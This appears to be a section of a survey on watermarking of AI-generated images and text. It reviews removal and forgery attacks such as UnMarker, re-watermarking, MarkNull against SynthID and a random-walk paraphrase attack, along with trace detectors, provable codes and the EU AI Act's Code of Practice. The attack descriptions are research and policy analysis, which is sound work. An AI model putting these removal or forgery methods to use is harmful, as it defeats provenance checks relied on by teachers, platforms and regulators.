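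Later tests give conflicting results on how universal UnMarker is. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, found that it removed a mark hidden in the starting noise from all 186 pictures tested. In tests by Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MARKNULL*, detectors could still read an average of 92% of the message bits across eight schemes after UnMarker, although Tree-Ring's detection rate fell from 100% to 46%. Cropping may explain part of the difference. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that UnMarker cut Tree-Ring's detection rate to 18% when it also cropped the picture by 10%. Without the crop, UnMarker removed the mark less effectively than OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o did.

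### Writing a second mark over the first

Adding a watermark and removing one are similar tasks, since both require a small, invisible change that alters a detector's result. Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (*Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, 2026) therefore used watermarking programs as removal tools. They first trained a classifier to recognise which of eight schemes had marked a picture. It was right 95% of the time on pictures like its training data and 88% on a different collection, where it also mistook a third of unmarked pictures for marked ones. They then added a second mark, chosen to suit the first. For marks added to finished pictures, a second mark from the same scheme usually damaged the first mark most.

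The attacker needed no key and made no detector queries. The tests did not include SynthID. The table shows the results for photographs at a 1% false positive rate. Reading 50% of the bits correctly is no better than chance.

| Original mark | Pictures still detected | Message bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 3% | 51% |
| Stable Signature | 4% | 54% |
| Video Seal | 5% | 52% |
| StegaStamp | 22% | 59% |
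| Tree-Ring | 28% | carries no message |
| ZoDiac | 46% | carries no message |
| WAM | 86% | 71% |
| RoSteALS | 99% | 75% |

Bulychev and colleagues call re-watermarking reliable, but the results in the top half of the table support this better than those in the bottom half. RoSteALS lost its message, because its error correction fails when more than about a tenth of the bits are wrong, but its detector still recognised almost every picture. Against WAM, ordinary regeneration worked far better than re-watermarking. The main advantage of re-watermarking is image quality. When the watermark had been added to a finished picture and the attacker knew which scheme was used, re-watermarking caused less than half the visual damage of the strongest regeneration attacks.

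It also lets an attacker forge a claim of origin. The new message remained readable, with about 99% of its bits correct in most cases, so whoever marked the picture last could claim to own it. Craver and his co-authors described this kind of ownership dispute in the 1990s, and anyone can now download the tools to create one.

### SynthID under attack

Cao and colleagues' MarkNull attack targets the link between a picture and its starting noise. It uses a public image generator to estimate the noise, then adjusts the picture's latent until the two are no longer correlated, while keeping the visible picture close to the original. It needs no detector or knowledge of the watermarking scheme. A faster version trains a network to do the same in half a second per picture.

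Cao and colleagues tested MarkNull on nine schemes, with 100 pictures each. Among the eight that carry messages, the average share of bits read correctly fell from 99.8% to 53.1%, which they describe as close to guessing. This average overstates the attack's success because two of the schemes fell to about 42%. A result below 50% means that some bits have flipped, so a defender could recover information by reversing them, a point Cao and colleagues make about rival attacks on video. If deviations in both directions count, the average distance from chance is about seven percentage points instead of three. The detection rate for Tree-Ring, the ninth scheme, fell to 43%, and several older attacks reduced it further. MarkNull had the best average score on the paper's combined measure of image quality.

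They also attacked SynthID on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator, then asked Gemini whether each still carried the mark. MarkNull removed it from all 20, as did seven of the eight other attacks, including UnMarker and ordinary regeneration with a diffusion model. The eighth, a weaker form of regeneration that compresses and reconstructs the picture, failed on all 20, which shows that Gemini could find the mark when it was present. The attacks did not use Gemini's answers, though a real attacker could.

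The attack succeeded on all 20 pictures, but a sample that small is compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%. Even so, this is direct evidence that a determined user can remove SynthID from many pictures. By the paper's figures, a milder setting also removed every mark and changed each pixel by about 14 brightness steps on average. That is a larger change than StegaStamp's mark makes, although a perceptual measure rated the pictures as similar.

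Google DeepMind's own results concern a different threat, everyday editing. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version offered to partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of edit. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it detected 99.98% of marked pictures, compared with 90.6% for the best rival. With several edits combined at their harshest settings, SynthID-O still detected 98%, and the best rival 56%. This is a large improvement in robustness to editing since 1998, when the combined distortions that StirMark introduced defeated every product. Human raters also noticed fewer flaws from SynthID-O's marks than from any rival's.

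Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they aim to make attacks require too many resources to carry out at scale. They say they made SynthID robust to weak regeneration, which failed in Cao's test. But the faster version of MarkNull also removed all 20 marks, and at half a second per picture, the time required is no longer much of an obstacle.

### Schemes built against removal and forgery

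Tree-Ring and similar schemes use the same pattern in every picture, which also makes them easy to forge. An attacker with one marked picture can estimate its starting noise and adjust an unmarked picture until its own estimated noise matches. Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, found that detectors for several such schemes accepted nearly all of these forgeries. The reverse attack removes a watermark by adjusting a marked picture to move its estimated noise away from the pattern. It reduced AUROC below 0.1 for four schemes, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

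A score that low shows that the mark has been inverted, not erased, so Zhu and colleagues' detector flags pictures whose noise is either close to the pattern or suspiciously far from it. They also vary the pattern's position, and the generation step at which they insert it, according to the picture's content, and the detector works out both from the suspect picture. A pattern copied from a portrait will therefore usually be in the wrong place for a landscape. In tests against three removal and three forgery attacks, their scheme did better than existing ones on average and in the worst case. But they assume that the attacker doesn't know how the scheme works, which breaks Kerckhoffs' principle. An attacker who did know could target the right position and step.

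Google also ties SynthID's pattern to the content of each picture, so copying the mark to another picture should fail. As a further check against forgery, Gowal and colleagues suggest accepting a mark only if the picture also resembles one in a database of generated images. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) proposes a defence specifically against UnMarker.

*Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) avoids secret marks. A public cryptographic function turns the author's identity, the prompt and some random bits into the starting noise. To claim a picture, the author reveals these inputs, and an adjudicator regenerates the picture and estimates how often random noise would produce one so similar. In the paper's examples, the chance is below 2⁻⁵⁰ per attempt, even after compression or regeneration. A thief who added a second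 watermark would still lack such a proof. The method helps people who want credit for a picture, but it can't expose someone who wants to hide that a picture came from AI.

### Traces of removal

A removal method may erase the watermark but leave a recognisable trace of its own. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained a separate classifier for each of six removal methods, including UnMarker and Zhao's regeneration attack. At a target false positive rate of 1%, each classifier detected at least 99% of the images that had passed through its method. Of 750 attacked images from five of the methods, only one had lost its watermark, stayed close to the watermarked version and evaded the classifier.

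File formats and sizes did not explain the result, which stayed the same when the researchers converted every picture to an uncompressed format. Similar but lighter, harmless processing triggered the classifiers at most 4% of the time. Ordinary JPEG compression was a bigger problem, cutting detection of UnMarker's traces to 70%. Each classifier was trained on examples from the method it was built to detect, so the results don't show that it would detect a new one. MarkNull was not among the six methods. Cao and colleagues built their own detector for it, which caught over 90% of attacked pictures for one scheme but had trouble telling attacked pictures from untouched ones when the faster version of MarkNull was used.

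An attacker can also adjust a picture to fool a particular classifier. Goonatilake and Ateniese fooled one with 99.97% of pictures from one removal method, but a newly trained classifier then separated the altered pictures from clean ones perfectly.

A trace is evidence that a picture went through a certain kind of processing, not that AI made it, because running a genuine photograph through a remover could leave the same trace. Goonatilake and Ateniese show that if a watermark is undetectable without the key, no practical test of the picture alone can determine whether the remover started with a marked or an unmarked picture. *RemTraceNet* (2026) presents another trace detector and adds that such a detector cannot recover the lost message, the key or the owner's identity. Its experiments did not test whether the detector could distinguish malicious removal from every kind of innocent editing.

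False alarms limit what a platform could do with these classifiers. Suppose 1,000 of a million uploaded pictures have had a watermark removed. A classifier that catches 99% of them at a 1% false positive rate would flag 990 pictures correctly and about 9,990 wrongly. Goonatilake and Ateniese therefore recommend treating the scores as a reason to look more closely, not as proof.

Better removers may also leave fewer traces. The same researchers prove, in an idealised model, that a remover could leave none if it kept a picture's content and redrew the remaining detail with exactly the variation found among clean pictures. They do not know how to build such a remover for real image generators.

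## Can every watermark be removed, and what is a removable one worth?

The attacks described so far beat particular designs, and a designer could hope to counter each one with a better mark. Zhao and colleagues' proof covers every detector, but only for marks that barely change a picture. In 1998, Petitcolas and colleagues left open whether any mark can withstand an attack designed to defeat it. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that none can if the attacker has two tools, which they consider realistic.

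The theorem concerns strong watermarks, defined as those that no attacker with limited computing power can remove without clearly lowering quality. It doesn't rule out weak watermarks, which need only survive a stated set of changes, such as the replacement of up to a tenth of the words.

### The random-walk attack

The attacker starts with a prompt and one watermarked answer. They have no key or detector and don't know which scheme produced the watermark. But they can judge how well a text answers the prompt, and they can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often.

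The attacker repeatedly changes the marked answer in one place, for example by blanking out a few words and letting a small language model fill the gap. After each change, they check whether the new version is at least as good as the original marked answer. If it is, they make the next change to that version. If not, they discard it and try a different change. The meaning may drift along the way, but a student who wants to cheat only needs an essay that would earn the same grade as the one the model wrote.

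The loop amounts to a random walk among good answers. If the walk can get from any good answer to any other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle, it eventually mixes, meaning that the chance of being at a particular answer no longer depends on where the walk began. The final probabilities depend on the prompt, the quality standard and how the attacker makes changes, but not on the key. The detector therefore flags the final text no more often than it flags text unrelated to the key, which is its false positive rate. If that rate is 1 in 10,000, the attack fails about once in 10,000 tries. The designer can't prevent this by marking a larger share of all good answers, because the false positive rate would rise too.

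The simplified version of the theorem guarantees a success rate of only about one half, because it assumes that the walk mixes only when the marked answer is of at least median quality. The full version extends the assumption to weaker answers, which brings the guaranteed rate arbitrarily close to 1 minus the false positive rate. If half of all changes pass the quality check and the walk needs 200 accepted steps, the attacker must try about 400 changes. But the theorem doesn't include an estimate of how many steps a real text needs.

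Some prompts have only one good answer, such as a set of equations with a single solution. The walk can't move to another good answer in that case, but the model can't embed a watermark either, because it has no choice of answer. In a thought experiment, Zhang and colleagues consider a prompt with N good answers, to which an attacker adds an arbitrary numerical condition that only about one in N of them meets. A model able to satisfy the condition would have, on average, one good answer left, and so no freedom to embed a watermark. Models in 2023 could not do this, but the example shows why the researchers expect attacks to become easier as models become more capable.

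### The first tests

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on news articles of about 200 tokens written by Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model. T5, a weaker model, refilled the gaps. A program trained on human preferences judged quality, with GPT-3.5 as a second check. GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, then compared the texts before and after. Its score could range from −1, for always strongly preferring the original, to +1, for always strongly preferring the attacked version.

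| Watermark | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | GPT-4's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
| Unigram, a green-list variant built to resist edits | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| EXP, which leaves word probabilities unchanged | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

These averages cover only the texts on which the attack succeeded, so they don't show how often it fails. The researchers also chose the number of steps so that the average z-score would fall below 1.645, the detection threshold for a 5% false positive rate. A fully mixed walk would bring the average to about zero. The test shows that small, checked changes can weaken three different watermarks with little loss of quality, but the walks stopped before the point the theorem describes.

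The quality check was essential. When T5 wrote 40 articles by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version every time. A similar attack on pictures weakened two image watermarks, including Stable Signature, by repeatedly redrawing small random squares, but the model doing the redrawing was not much weaker than the one under attack. In their blog post *Watermarking in the Sand*, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) called the attack a "proof of concept" that works neither perfectly nor very efficiently.

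### Do the assumptions hold?

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions on texts from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. To test mixing, they took two answers to the same prompt, ran a walk of up to 1,000 steps from one, and asked a language model which answer the result came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. The models identified the right origin in all 4,555 tests, though some tests needed a stronger model to settle them.

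This is good evidence against full mixing, but an attacker doesn't need full mixing. Edits can replace the word choices that carry a story's mark without changing its plot. In the same study, changing one sentence at a time removed one scheme's mark from 75% of texts, even though the models could still trace texts to their origins.

The results on quality are more damaging to the attack. Harel-Canada and colleagues collected human judgements of 795 altered texts and compared them with those of automatic judges. The best judge, a specially trained GPT-4o, scored 77% on a measure that combines wrong approvals and wrong rejections. People rated about a quarter of the texts it approved as worse than the originals. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that judging whether an answer is good is no harder than writing a good one, but these judges were not accurate enough to meet that assumption.

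Across three watermarks and seven ways of changing the text, the attack removed the watermark 26% of the time. After human reviewers excluded texts that had become worse, the rate fell to about 10%. An attacker would choose the method that works best, so the table gives the highest removal rate for each watermark after human review.

| Watermark | What the attacker changed at each step | Mark removed | Removed without loss of quality |
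|---|---|---|---|
| KGW (green lists) | Six tokens in a row | 32% | 23% |
| SIR (colours depend on the meaning of the preceding text) | One sentence | 75% | 49% |
| Adaptive (marks only unpredictable words) | The whole document | 45% | 18% |

The reviewers were ten volunteers who read at most 20 texts for each combination, so the figures in the last column are rough. The test was strict on the attacker, because it counted a mark as removed only if the score fell within two standard deviations of the average for unmarked text. A detector used to accuse people would need a higher threshold and would miss more of the attacked texts. But rewriting a whole document took 213 seconds per step, or about six hours for 100 steps.

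Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small changes can connect all good answers. Turning one good story into a very different one may require passing through a muddled mixture of the two, which the quality check would reject. Good answers may then form separate islands. A few islands would barely weaken the theorem. If the walk mixes within each of 100 islands, the chance of detection is at most 100 times the false positive rate, or 1% if that rate is 1 in 10,000. With millions of islands, the same calculation gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

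The theorem is sound, but the tools of 2025 only partly met its assumptions. Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that better automatic judges could make the attack practical. Their results also have little bearing on attacks aimed at a particular kind of watermark, such as paraphrase and regeneration attacks, which don't depend on a long random walk.

### What designers can prove

Weak watermarks can also come with proofs. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) replaces the random bits that a model uses to choose its words with bits that only look random. The secret key is a list of rules, each requiring an even number of ones among a few positions. The model's word choices tend to follow these bits, so the detector can recover a rough copy of the bits from the text and count how many rules hold. In unmarked text, about half hold by chance.

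If each rule covers t positions and a share p of the recovered bits are wrong at random, a rule holds with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2p)ᵗ/2. With five positions per rule and 20% of the bits wrong, that is 53.9%. Over 10,000 rules, this 3.9-point surplus over 50% gives a z-score of about 7.8, if the rules behave independently.

Christ and Gunn proved that their detector still works after cropping and after random replacement of bits, as long as the share replaced is fixed and below one half. It also works after random deletions if the text has few repeated words. In each case, the remaining text must be long and unpredictable enough. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, chiefly that certain noisy equations are hard to solve. Under the same assumptions, no efficient test can tell marked from unmarked output without the key, so the mark can't cause any loss of quality that such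 a test could find.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the errors Christ and Gunn consider fall at random and leave part of the signal, whereas the random walk can continue until none is left. People who reword a text also don't change words at random. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) notes that a watermark may tolerate only independent changes even when the code it is built on tolerates any limited set of wrong bits.

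Insertions and deletions are especially hard to withstand because they shift everything that follows, as the jitter attack did to music in 1998. In *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed codes that survive such edits, even ones chosen by an opponent. Their codes for strings of zeros and ones tolerate a share of edits that shrinks as the text grows. If the limit were the square root of the length, for example, a string of 10,000 bits could tolerate 100 edits, or 1%. Their codes with much larger alphabets tolerate a fixed share but need text that allows more freedom in word choice.

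Another approach is to mark the meaning of an answer instead of its wording. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) presents a method that needs only complete outputs from the model and a program that turns each output into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Such a mark should resist paraphrasing better. But Zhang's attacker accepts a different essay of equal quality, so a mark in the meaning would still not be strong.

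### What a weak mark is good for

Zhang and colleagues see three uses for weak watermarks: helping developers keep AI-generated text out of training data, making cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient, and tracing exact copies of a text or picture. In the first case, most people who post AI text have no reason to remove the mark. Cheats and propagandists do, but many won't take the trouble. Edelman and colleagues ask regulators to base rules on a realistic view of what watermarks can do.

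Open-weight models limit even these uses. Anyone who runs a language model on their own machine can leave out the step that adds the watermark, so watermarking by the large companies covers only people who use their services. People who want to avoid the watermark will use those services only while they are noticeably better than the free alternatives.

A missing mark is weak evidence that a person wrote a text. Suppose a teacher receives 1,000 essays, half of them from AI, and the detector finds a mark in 60% of the AI essays. The 700 or so unmarked essays then include 200 from AI, or 29%. Each company's detector also looks only for that company's mark, so a negative result doesn't rule out text from another company's model.

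A detected mark can be strong evidence, but only if the threshold is high. A 5% false positive rate, as in Zhang's experiments, would wrongly flag 25 of the 500 human essays. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the teacher could expect one false alarm in about 20 such batches. Even a correct result shows only that the model processed the text, perhaps just to proofread it. Anthropic also warns that people may have changed the text or combined it with other material afterwards. A school that bans all use of AI could act on such a result, but one that allows AI proofreading would need other evidence.

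### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Despite these limits, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark generated audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect them. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

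The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by independent experts and published in June 2026, sets out how providers can comply. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission has confirmed that signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the Commission's list.

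The Code is based on the view that no single technique is good enough. For images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs, it generally requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is sufficient. Very short text is exempt, but the duty covers plain text longer than 200 tokens. After people reworded green-list text, it took about four times that many tokens to detect the watermark. The Code accepts that text watermarks may be less reliable.

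Measure 3.2, on reliability, requires providers to measure how accurately they detect unaltered content and how that accuracy varies with the content's length, variety and meaning. They must demonstrate low error rates on their own output and on other content. Measure 3.3, on robustness, lists ordinary changes that marks should survive, including compression, cropping, printing and scanning, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Providers must also assess copying, removal and regeneration attacks, choosing those that are plausible for their product.

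Neither measure sets a maximum error rate, and until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may use their own tests. Unlike the record industry in 1997, the Code calls for robustness only where technically feasible, which is more realistic but leaves regulators with little to enforce. Paraphrasing, for example, is on the list of ordinary changes, yet Anthropic, a signatory, names it as a reason why Claude's mark may be undetectable. Plain text also lacks the second layer that can make up for a weak watermark in a picture.

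The rules also only partly cover open-weight models. Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to models by themselves, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. A company that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model must mark the chatbot's output. The law firm Reed Smith notes that Article 50 also covers open-source systems, but that the Commission's guidelines distinguish them from components such as models. The Code encourages model developers to build in watermarking and forbids signatories to offer or promote removal tools, but a person can still run a model at home without the watermark.

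### Who may use the detector?

The Code generally requires providers to offer free detection to anyone who may encounter their content. For plain text, though, they may restrict the watermark detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, until the technology improves. The Code's stated reason is that unreliable results could mislead the public. Restricting access also makes it harder for attackers to test altered texts until one escapes detection, a danger that Petitcolas and colleagues described in 1998. But it doesn't protect against Zhang's random walk, which doesn't use the detector.

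By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use. That would make it easier to check a text against several companies' marks.

As of December 2026, Claude's text detector is in private preview. Anthropic offers it to the kinds of experts that the Code lists, including educational organisations, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access. Anyone can use a free tool to check a file for Claude's signed metadata. For the text watermark, though, a school may be able to test an essay when the student who wrote it cannot.
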